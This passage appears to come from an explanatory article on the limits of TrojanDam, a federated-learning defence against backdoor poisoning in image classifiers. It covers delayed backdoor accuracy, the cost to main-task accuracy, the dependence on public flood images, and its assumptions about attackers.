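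TrojanDam mostly delays a persistent attacker rather than stopping one. In one long test, backdoor accuracy reached 35% in round 588 with 200 flood images and in round 2,104 with 800. The larger set lowered main-task accuracy to 86.7%, compared with 90.2% in a run without an attack, though the paper claims in a heading that the method does not degrade the main task.

The defence also needs suitable public images. In the CIFAR-10 tests they came from CIFAR-100, which also contains small colour photographs but has different classes. When Dai and colleagues replaced the flood images with handwritten characters or pure noise, the backdoor accuracy of a Chameleon attack rose from about 23% to between 56% and 72%. An operator with an unusual type of data would have to find public images that are varied enough, and could confirm the choice only by simulating attacks.

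The server doesn't need to know the number of attackers, but the method assumes that they make up no more than half of the clients in each round. It also needs values for the size of each public dataset, the share of weights to train and the penalty. Hardening must start early enough to protect the model. In the main tests it began 30 rounds before the attack, when the model was already about 78% accurate, so those tests don't show how well it would protect against an attacker present from the first round. Because the server selects convolution kernels, using the method on a language model would require a different way of choosing which weights to protect.
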